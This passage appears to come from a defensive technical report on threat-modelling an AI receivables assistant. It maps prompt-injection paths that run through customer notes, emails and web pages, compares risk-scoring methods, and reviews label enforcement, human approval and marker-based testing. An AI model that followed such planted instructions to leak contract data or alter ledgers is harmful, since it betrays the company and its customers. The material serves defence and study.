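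The other answer is to use finer labels. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) replaces the single label "sensitive" with categories such as personal data, credentials and internal instructions. Every node that data can reach from a sensitive source inherits that source's categories, so the final report can show whether a path carries passwords or names. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* keeps a list of the individual records an agent has seen and checks it against the recipient before anything leaves. Because the check uses this list, it may catch a paraphrase that a filter on the outgoing text would miss.

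Both methods refine the sensitivity label. Refining the untrusted label is harder because it means deciding which texts influenced the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that gives each of the model's replies the combined label of everything the model had read. Its designers admit this may be too cautious and describe an alternative by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which software works out which messages influenced a reply and has the model rewrite it from only those, so the new reply needs only their labels. If the assistant had read a stranger's email but based its answer entirely on the contract, the rewritten answer would count as trusted.

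*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its own system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES at detecting when untrusted data influences an agent's actions. In 140 cases where the data had no effect on the agent's later action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised only one. That result would remove most of the objection if it held everywhere, but in 14 cases where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES did so in nine. NeuroTaint also missed three of 40 cases in which untrusted data affected the agent's choice of action. A missed path does more harm than a false alarm because nobody will look at it again.

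The receivables assistant is close to the worst case for this method. A customer's note, their emails, the contract and the ledger entry may all contain the same names, dates and amounts for the same invoice, so it is hard to tell from the assistant's answer which of them it relied on.

Sometimes untrusted text is also supposed to influence what the assistant does. When a clerk asks it to change a due date to the one agreed in a customer's email, the email has to determine the date entered in the ledger. A perfect tracking system would still correctly mark that change as influenced by untrusted text, whether or not the customer had invented the agreement. To find out whether the agreement is real, someone has to compare the email with the contract or ask the colleague who supposedly agreed to the new date.

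## Scoring risk for agents, tools and datasets

The search found 30 paths through the receivables assistant, and the company can't close them all at once. It may also run dozens of other agents, each with its own map. Scores help it decide which path and which agent to deal with first, provided everyone calculates them the same way.

There are three main ways to score risk. Microsoft's Defender checks for features that make an agent easier to attack or more harmful after an attack. OWASP's AIVSS formula rates the severity of an attack from 0 to 10. The third method estimates how much each attack path will cost in an average year.

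### Risk factors in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft describes four features that make an agent a priority in Defender:

| Feature | Why it matters | Does the receivables assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | A theft through the agent can look like ordinary use | Yes, in three of its four datasets |
| Exposure to indirect prompt injection | Outsiders' text can reach tools that do harm | Yes |
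| High autonomy | Nobody checks an action before it happens | Yes |
| Coordinator role | The agent directs other agents | No |

Risk depends more on combinations of features than on any single feature. Microsoft considers an attack much more likely to succeed if an agent is both highly autonomous and exposed to injection, and Defender recommends adding human approval for such agents. The receivables assistant has both features and can also access sensitive data, so it would be near the top of most companies' risk lists.

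An attacker who misleads a coordinator agent can affect every agent it directs. Some coordinators also talk to customers, which makes them easier for attackers to reach. Suppose the company adds a coordinator that passes customers' questions to the receivables assistant and a refund agent. The coordinator might have no tools of its own, so reviewing only its tools would miss the risk. Its score should cover everything the other two agents can do at its request.

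Defender also draws attack paths, which show how an attacker could get from an entry point to something valuable. Microsoft's two examples both start at an API exposed to the internet, and one leads to an agent with sensitive data and the other to a coordinator. The receivables assistant has no such API, because only clerks can write to it, but customers' text still gets in through the notes field. A team that uses Defender should check whether its attack paths include entry points like the notes field.

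Microsoft's description doesn't include a formula for combining the features, but that matters little to a company choosing ten of its 200 agents for a closer look. The features describe the whole agent, so they don't help the team choose between the assistant's 30 paths. They may also change, since Microsoft labels Defender's protection for agents a preview, and Rayani (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Security*, announced further updates to agent security in November.

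### OWASP's AIVSS formula

AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate the severity of a software flaw. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether they need an account, and what damage they could do. A calculator then looks up a score that experts have given to similar answers and adjusts it to produce a base score from 0 to 10.

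In version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP starts from this base score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

```
uplift = (10 - CVSS base) x (sum of ten factors / 10) x threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS base + uplift) x mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, partly because a prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. It stays at 1.00 unless the assessor can show that the protection works. OWASP chose 0.67 by judgement and plans to adjust it once companies report results.

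Each of the ten factors gets 0, 0.5 or 1. For the receivables assistant, an assessor might score them like this:

| Factor | Condition for a full point | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without approval | 1.0 | No tool call needs approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1.0 | It can email anyone and write off debts |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1.0 | It works from clerks' messages |
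| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | It mostly reads what one request needs |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1.0 | The model freely chooses each step |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | Some logs exist, but the ledger's doesn't name the clerk |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
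| Identity | Can take on new roles as it runs | 0.5 | It uses different identities for different tools |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or run code | 0.0 | Its configuration is fixed |

The factors add up to 6.0. Suppose the assessor is scoring the path from a customer's note, through the contract library, to an outgoing email, and gives it an invented CVSS base of 7.0:

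```
uplift = (10 - 7.0) x (6.0 / 10) x 0.97 = 1.746
AIVSS  = (7.0 + 1.746) x 1.00           = 8.746, rounded to 8.7
```

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical. Small disagreements about the factors hardly matter. For example, an assessor who gave the tools only half a point would get 8.6, which is High.

However, large changes to the agent also have little effect on the score. If the company made clerks approve every action, the autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would only fall to 8.5. If the assessor also counted those approvals as strong mitigation, the score would fall to 5.7, which is Medium. The choice of mitigation factor therefore affects the score far more than any of the ten factors. With strong mitigation, no attack can score above 6.7, however much damage it could do.

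### What changed between versions

Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and still appears to be the latest. Its results are very different from those of version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS base with the sum of the factors and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. Version 0.5 had no mitigation factor, and its ten factors included goal-driven planning, which version 0.8 replaces with language.

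| OWASP's example | CVSS base | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 3.0, Low | 7.1, High |
| An employee poisons an agent's document collection | 5.8 | 5.7, Medium | 8.9, High |
| An attacker plants code in a software library | 9.3 | 5.0, Medium | 9.7, Critical |

Averaging cut the software library example's score from 9.3 to 5.0 because the agent's own abilities added little to the attack, even though the planted code gives the attacker complete control of the machine. In version 0.8, the uplift can only raise the base score. This change accounts for nearly all of the increase, since the new formula would give 9.4 even with the old factor scores.

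In the changed-goal example, the formula accounts for only about half of the increase, since it would give 5.2 with the old factor scores. The rest comes from OWASP assigning higher factor scores to a very similar scenario, which suggests that two careful assessors could also differ by a couple of points.

All ten of OWASP's worked examples now score High or Critical, though six used to score Medium or Low. OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no effective mitigation, so high scores are not surprising. But a company with 50 unprotected agents might find that nearly everything on its list is High or Critical. It should record which version of the scoring system it used, because the same inputs that gave the assistant 8.7 would have given about 6.3 under version 0.5.

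Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most companies can keep AIVSS scores up to date. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a change may affect the risk. OpenAI's Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them affected the risk, a company using Codex would have had to rescore a single weakness at least 15 times. Westcott works for a company that sells a different approach, and the 3% is an assumption, but a yearly review would clearly miss many relevant changes.

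He also says that AIVSS needs a published software vulnerability to start from. OWASP's own examples don't support this, because they are invented scenarios without one.

### Expected yearly loss

The third method gives each path an amount of money:

```
expected yearly loss = attempts per year
                       x chance that the model complies
                       x chance that other controls miss it
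                       x loss from one success
```

The table applies it to three of the receivables assistant's paths. All the inputs are invented. In practice, the compliance rates would come from tests of the agent.

| Path | Attempts | Model complies | Controls miss it | Loss | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer note to contract library to email | 4 | 5% | 50% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
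| Web page to customer records to requested web address | 20 | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Mailbox to ledger | 10 | 3% | 20% | $50,000 | $3,000 |

The third number in each row should be the chance that the controls miss an attack that the model has complied with. Text that misleads the model may also be more likely to get past a filter, so a test on ordinary attacks could overstate how well the filter works.

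The yearly loss is a long-run average that no single year would match. The contract path would produce 4 × 5% × 50% = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years, costing $400,000. If the attempts are independent, the company would have no losses on any of the three paths in about seven years out of ten. A few years without a loss are therefore poor evidence that the estimates are too high.

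To score a dataset or tool, the team adds up the paths that run through it:

| Part | Paths through it | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | All three | $63,000 |
| Customer records | Contract path and web path | $60,000 |
| Contract library | Contract path | $40,000 |
| Email tool | Contract path | $40,000 |
| Web-fetch tool | Web path | $20,000 |
| Mailbox | Ledger path | $3,000 |
| Ledger tool | Ledger path | $3,000 |

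These amounts overlap, so adding them together overstates the expected loss. The datasets and tools add up to $166,000, but the company expects to lose only $63,000. The contract path's $40,000, for example, appears under the customer records, the contract library and the email tool because the attack needs all three. Breaking the path at any one of them would save the $40,000, and breaking it at a second would save nothing more.

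Each amount is the most the company could save on these paths by changing that part. Customer records have the highest score of any dataset or tool because an attacker can plant text in them on one path and steal from them on another. If the company removed only the notes field, it would save the first path's $40,000 but not the second path's $20,000.

Readers can use the same table to compare treatments. Switching to a model that complies half as often would halve every row and leave $31,500. Blocking the first two paths would leave $3,000, even with the old model.

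### Scoring a system that has no flaw

CVSS rates individual flaws, but the GitHub attack described earlier combined parts that all worked as designed. To score such an attack, an assessor has to treat the combination as a flaw and estimate its severity. The base of 7.0 for the contract path was such a guess. With a base of 2.1, the same path would score 6.7, or Medium. An assessor who entered 0 because nothing was broken would still get 5.8, entirely from the ten factors.

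OWASP partly answers this objection. The current version of CVSS scores damage to other systems separately, so an assessor can count everything the agent's tools can reach. OWASP also advises that if the uplift is much larger than the base score, the company should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because repairing the underlying weakness will not help much. This is good advice for the receivables assistant, which has nothing to repair. But the final score still depends on a base score that two reasonable people could set several points apart.

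Expected loss avoids this problem because it depends only on how often an attack would succeed and how much damage it would do. Defender's features don't require a flaw either.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 or 1 to 5 and multiply the two. These ratings are ordinal, so they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. A 2 is worse than a 1, but it may be twice as bad or 50 times as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

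Suppose the team scores an attack's frequency as 1 if it succeeds at most once in ten years, and 2 if it succeeds more often, up to once a year. It scores losses as 1 if they are under $100,000, and 2 if they are between $100,000 and $1 million.

| Path | Successes per year | Frequency rating | Loss rating | Product | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $40,000 |
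| Web | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Ledger | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $3,000 |

The web path scores twice as high as the contract path but has half the expected loss. The loss rating treats $100,000 and $400,000 as equal, while the frequency rating separates the two paths even though their frequencies differ by only a factor of two. If the lowest frequency band had been "less than once in ten years", the contract path would also have scored 4. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) objects to risk matrices in general because people choose the band boundaries arbitrarily.

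*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Matrices are especially unreliable when the rarest events do the most harm. In such cases, according to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, a matrix can reverse the true order of the risks and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An agent's paths can easily fit this pattern, since strangers may send crude attacks every week, while a serious theft of contracts takes more preparation and so is likely to be rarer.

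OWASP advises assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. But the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings, so half a point for memory counts as much as half a point for powerful tools. It is best to use only the final band and to treat the number as a rough way of reaching it.

Multiplication is valid in the expected-loss method because its inputs are counts, probabilities and amounts of money, so doubling a value, such as from two attempts to four, represents twice as much of what is being measured.

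### Attackers change paths

An attacker who can no longer use email may switch to web addresses. If the contract path's four attempts all moved to web addresses and succeeded as often, blocking email would save nothing, rather than the $40,000 implied by the table.

The team can allow for this by grouping paths according to what the attacker wants. Nine of the 27 disclosure paths end with contract data leaving the company, one for each combination of three untrusted sources and three outbound channels. Restricting email closes three of the nine. The team should assume that attackers will try the other six, and count the full reduction in risk only if a change affects all nine.

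This makes the comparison between the two treatments less one-sided. Blocking two paths leaves $3,000 only if attackers give up, and the table covers only three of the assistant's 30 paths. A more resistant model would help on all 30, including those nobody has scored. However, attackers could cancel that benefit by trying twice as often, which takes little effort if an attempt is an email.

Defender and AIVSS handle this problem no better. A company that fixes its highest-scoring finding first may only move the attack to the second.

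### Invented probabilities

A figure of $40,000 may rest on four guesses, even though it looks audited. The number of attempts is especially uncertain because companies don't notice every attack. Even a tested compliance rate can mislead, because 5% might mean that every attack has a one-in-20 chance of working or that one wording in 20 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who found that wording would keep using it.

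One reply is to give up on amounts and only rank the paths. OWASP is working with partners on a companion to AIVSS based on decision tables, and CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, published by a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, contains an unfinished draft. An assessor answers three questions:

- Is there a known way to carry out the attack, and are attackers using it?
- Is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems?
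- Would the damage be contained, significant or critical to the whole organisation?

The table assigns each of the 27 possible sets of answers one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. The receivables assistant is a specialist, and prompt injection is a well-known method. If the team considers the theft of contracts or customer data significant, the first two paths are out-of-cycle, meaning the company should act before its next regular update. If the team considers a wrong ledger entry contained, the third path is scheduled. Evidence of real attacks would make the first two paths immediate.

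This method uses no arithmetic, so it avoids multiplying ranks, and anyone who disagrees with a result can point to the row they would change. But it puts the contract path and the web path in the same group, and it can't show whether a fix is worth its price.

The other reply is to keep the amounts but show how uncertain they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends using ranges of values and probability distributions instead of ratings. Suppose the team thinks each of its four inputs is probably right to within a factor of two. If all four were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, four equal and independent uncertainties combine to √4 = 2 times the size of one, so the result is probably right to within a factor of 2² = 4.

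| Path | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | $40,000 | $10,000 to $160,000 |
| Web | $20,000 | $5,000 to $80,000 |
| Ledger | $3,000 | $750 to $12,000 |

The first two ranges overlap so much that either path could be the more expensive. The ledger path probably ranks last, as it does in the decision table. Some errors don't affect the order. For example, if the testers' attacks were too weak and every compliance rate is too low by the same factor, correcting the rates would raise all three losses by that factor.

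A team can make some decisions even with ranges this wide. A control that reliably stopped the contract losses would be worth buying at $5,000 a year but not at $300,000, wherever in the range the actual loss falls. The team needs better estimates only if the price is between $10,000 and $160,000, and it can then start with the input it knows least about.

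## Choosing where to break the path

An attack needs every link in its path, so the company can stop it by breaking any one of them. The table ranks the options by how much protection each still gives if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

| Cut | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a source, tool or channel | No attack can use that part | Whatever the part was for | Another tool does the same job, or someone adds the part back |
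| Narrow it | A limit on what one attack can reach | Work to set up and maintain the limit | The limit is too wide, or an allowed service passes data on |
| Split the agent | No part can complete a path alone | More building, and less detail passed between parts | One part passes a stranger's text to another |
| Enforce data labels in code | The software blocks every call that breaks the rules | Some legitimate tasks | A label is wrong, a tool is hostile, or the rules allow something harmful |
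| Require a person's approval | Nothing happens until someone agrees | Time and attention | The person agrees to a harmful request |
| Filter inputs | Nothing | Some legitimate text | The attacker finds wording that gets through |
| Rely on the model's resistance | Nothing | Very little | The model complies |

### Removing and narrowing

The receivables assistant can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, however clever the planted text. But removing a tool breaks the path only if no remaining tool can do the same job. Removing the fetch tool would achieve little if the assistant could also run shell commands, because a command can request a web page too.

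Narrowing keeps the function but limits it. For example, replacing the builder's credentials with limited delegation would cut the number of contracts the assistant can reach from 5,000 to 30. If the damage is proportional to the number of contracts, the loss from one theft would fall from $400,000 to $2,400. The number of paths would stay the same, so a team that only counted paths would overlook one of its best options.

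Another option is to restrict which addresses the fetch tool can visit. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a travel assistant that visits only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has built itself. With that limit, the receivables assistant couldn't hide a balance in a web address, so the fetch tool would no longer be an outbound channel. Web pages would still be an untrusted source, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 disclosure paths and three tampering paths, or 21 in total.

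Limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Staff who run into a limit every week will ask to have it loosened, and after a few such changes it may no longer protect much.

### Splitting the agent and the Rule of Two

The name of Meta's rule comes from Google's Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the project's 2019 guideline, which allows code to have at most two of three features: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's three properties are untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three in one session, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

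Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The owner could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. The owner could also restrict C by letting the assistant send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. The receivables assistant exists to deal with customers' emails and accounts, so the company can't give up A or B and has to restrict C.

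Splitting the agent is another way to comply. One agent could read customers' emails and return only an invoice number, a date and an amount. A second agent, with access to the contract library and the ledger, would receive only those three values, which could be false but couldn't contain an instruction. Adding a free-text "comments" field later would remove that protection. The mailbox is sensitive as well as untrusted, so the reading agent must have no outbound channel. The split also loses detail, since a complaint about broken tiles doesn't fit any of the three fields.

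Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session, provided it can't switch back. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison likes the rule a lot but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe" even though such an agent can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means that whether an agent complies depends on what counts as "sensitive". The CV-screening agent described earlier would comply only if the company decided that its interview schedule was not sensitive.

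Counting properties within one session leaves another gap. An agent with A and C could save a stranger's instruction in a report, and an agent with B and C could open that report the next day. The rule therefore works only if the report keeps its "untrusted" label. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, and warns that a design can comply with the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

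### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce labels

Software that checks every tool call can also apply the rule for combining labels, as Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, do. Both systems keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work and send that text to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools.

Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of Harrow Tiles' last three emails, to be sent to the finance team. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

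1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program that gets the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the finance team.
2. The software runs the program and stores the emails in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which goes into another variable.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels on the data against the company's policy.

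An instruction in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a step. The drawback is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. CaMeL therefore can't handle a request such as "read this email and do whatever it asks".

FIDES is more flexible:

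1. The software labels everything a tool returns with how far to trust it and who may read it.
2. If an item's label is more restrictive than that of the conversation so far, the software hides the item in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have the quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. The model can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the item's label.
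5. Before each tool call, the software checks the policy. For example, it may allow an action with consequences only in a trusted conversation, and let data go only to people who may read it.

The designers can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A single yes or no carries too little information to contain an instruction, so the policy may let the agent act on it.

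*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded against FIDES. A basic agent with the checks but no hidden variables also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings:

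| Tasks completed when nobody is attacking | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, FIDES's completion rate was about 30 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. The banking tasks are the closest match to the receivables assistant, and many of them involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to block. A better model won't complete those tasks under the policy, but it can complete others. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 made better use of the variables.

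The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on favourable conditions. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, so their labels couldn't miss an entry point. A company has to find its own entry points, such as the notes field where customers can write. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantee doesn't cover the WhatsApp attack, in which one server's description misdirected another server's tool. It controls only direct flows of data, so someone who could see which tools the agent called, and in what order, might still learn something.

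Kolluri and colleagues later built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES, to complete more tasks with fewer requests to people. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans the software would block. It can also ask a person to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of ten. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human help, and reduced the number of requests to people by a factor of up to 1.9. These results assume that people approve every request, so they don't measure how well people check. Vouching for an email also marks all of it as trusted, including any line the person didn't read carefully.

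Another 2026 system, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). On the receivables map, those arguments would include an email's recipient and the amount of a write-off. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracking labels still slow agents down substantially, and that developers need clearer rules for when they can safely relax a label.

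### What people notice when asked to approve

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is less safe than it sounds, because people approve many bad requests. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and saw one approval prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

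Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. But evidence from real use supports the result. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

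Reviewers were more careful in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these excess actions. A second group wrote rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven excess actions to the person, who still approved 46% of them.

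Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval prompt helps people reject unsafe requests. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests like this with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt repeated the user's original restriction and explained what the file had been made from.

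Most of that improvement came from giving people the information, however it was presented. A plain log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance. People using the better screen took twice as long, about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

| Test | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests people stopped |
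|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks and participants differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But people who see a bad request every few minutes probably stay more alert than people who see one a year. Attacks on a finance department are rare, so Anthropic's figure is likely to be the most realistic of the four. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found even less awareness when an attacker had turned the agent against its user. Only 8.6% of their 303 participants noticed, and in some scenarios experts did worse than other participants. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

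A company should ask for approval rarely, and when it does, it should show the approver what the action will do. The software should take this description from the tool call itself, because a misled model could describe a harmful action as harmless.

### Filters and the model's own resistance

An input filter scans incoming text for planted instructions, and a resistant model ignores many of those the filter misses. Both are worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other defences, but neither can guarantee protection. Willison reports that in one test, attackers who adapted their methods beat most of the 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

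Software that reviews the agent's actions is a stronger option, and now seems better than a tired person at recognising obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. It still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to get past it, down from 12% before improvements.

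Approval still ranks higher in the table because a person can find out things that are unavailable to any software in the loop, such as whether a colleague really agreed to a later due date. The two work well together because software can block the obvious cases, so people see fewer prompts.

### From 30 paths to two

The company now applies these cuts to the receivables assistant:

| Step | Disclosure paths | Tampering paths | Total | What the business loses |
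|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 | 30 | Nothing |
| Remove the fetch tool | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 2 | 14 | Automatic news about customers |
| Save external email as a draft | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 | 8 | Replies that go out without a clerk |
| Show chat replies as plain text | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 | 2 | Images and clickable links |
| Require approval for ledger changes | 0 | 2, with approval | 2 | About half a minute per change |

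Removing the fetch tool has the largest effect because the tool is both an outbound channel and the only way web pages get in. Clerks then have to look up news themselves or use a separate agent that has no access to company data.

The assistant can still email summaries to the finance team, but the software fixes the address and sends plain text so that no colleague's mail program loads an image from an attacker's server. The software saves messages to anyone else as plain-text drafts for a clerk to send, so customers may wait until the next morning for a reply that used to go out at night. The assistant can no longer complete these attack paths alone, but a hurried clerk could still send a draft that contains another customer's balance or false bank details. The company can reduce that risk by having the software fill in the recipient from the customer's record and the bank details from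 a fixed template.

Plain-text replies close the last automatic channel, as long as every program that displays them doesn't turn web addresses into links. Clerks lose their direct links to invoices. They could still copy an address into a browser or read information out to a caller, and no setting prevents that.

These three steps close all nine paths that could carry contract data out without a clerk's help, so an attacker can't just switch channels. If the clerks insist on keeping the news, the company could restrict the fetch tool instead of removing it. With the other steps in place, that would leave three paths instead of two, because a web page could still influence the ledger.

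The two remaining paths run from customer records and from the mailbox to the ledger. Closing them would stop the assistant from doing part of its job, since a customer's email is sometimes a good reason to change a due date. The company therefore requires a clerk to approve ledger changes. For a payment, the approval screen would show the amount and the payee. For a ledger change, it shows the amount, the customer who benefits, the old and new values, and the source of the new value. A clerk who sees "due date from customer's email, contract says 45 days" knows what to check.

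Whether this approval is worth its cost depends on how many bad changes the clerks stop. Suppose they approve ten changes a day, at 33 seconds each, on 220 working days a year. That takes about 20 hours, or $800 at $40 an hour. The expected loss on the path from the mailbox to the ledger was $3,000 a year. If clerks stop 13.6% of bad changes, approval saves about $400, and if they stop 75.8%, it saves about $2,300. Approval pays for itself if they stop at least 27%. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because approval also protects the path from customer records, which has no estimate yet, and catches honest mistakes such as writing off the wrong debt.

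### How much the limits allow

The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the receivables assistant even now. Removing the ledger tool would close the last two paths, but the assistant would still read customers' financial data.

Kolluri and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that software that provably blocks unsafe actions lets an agent do more without supervision. They add that tests that count only completed tasks miss this benefit. In their experiments, even basic enforcement reduced approval requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

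The disagreement is largely about how far a company can trust its own map. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the tools work as described, and one overlooked notes field can break it. The agencies' advice protects a company even if its map is wrong, because the agent can access little of value. But the advice also rules out useful work when the dangerous channels really are closed.

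There is a good case for using enforced limits to prevent disclosure, because anyone can check whether a chat reply loads an image or an email leaves without a clerk's approval. The strict position is more convincing for the ledger, where protection depends on clerks noticing a rare bad request, which people are poor at. The company could start without the ledger tool and have clerks enter changes themselves. It could connect the tool later, after planting some harmless false changes and measuring how many its clerks stop.

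## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

So far, the company has cut the receivables assistant's 30 paths to two only in its design. Answering Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?", requires evidence from the running system. The team has to check that the other 28 paths are actually closed and that the map is complete. It also has to repeat some of this work whenever the assistant changes.

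### Testing a path with harmless markers

A marker is an invented piece of data that the team can recognise wherever it turns up, such as a customer called Quillfen Ceramics with a balance of €7,316.42. The team plants markers in place of real secrets, so a successful test harms nobody. If each dataset has its own marker, the team can also tell which dataset leaked.

A test of the path from the mailbox, through the contract library, to email would go like this:

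1. Put a contract for the invented customer in the library.
2. From an outside account, email the shared mailbox an instruction to look up that contract and send its prices to an address the team controls.
3. Ask the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's mail.
4. Check whether the marker has arrived at that address.

The team should check the destination, because the assistant's own account and on-screen notices like the one in the SalesBleed attack are not good evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model, describes a good way to test web browsing. Every test environment ensures that the model encounters the planted attack, and a program then checks whether the attack worked.

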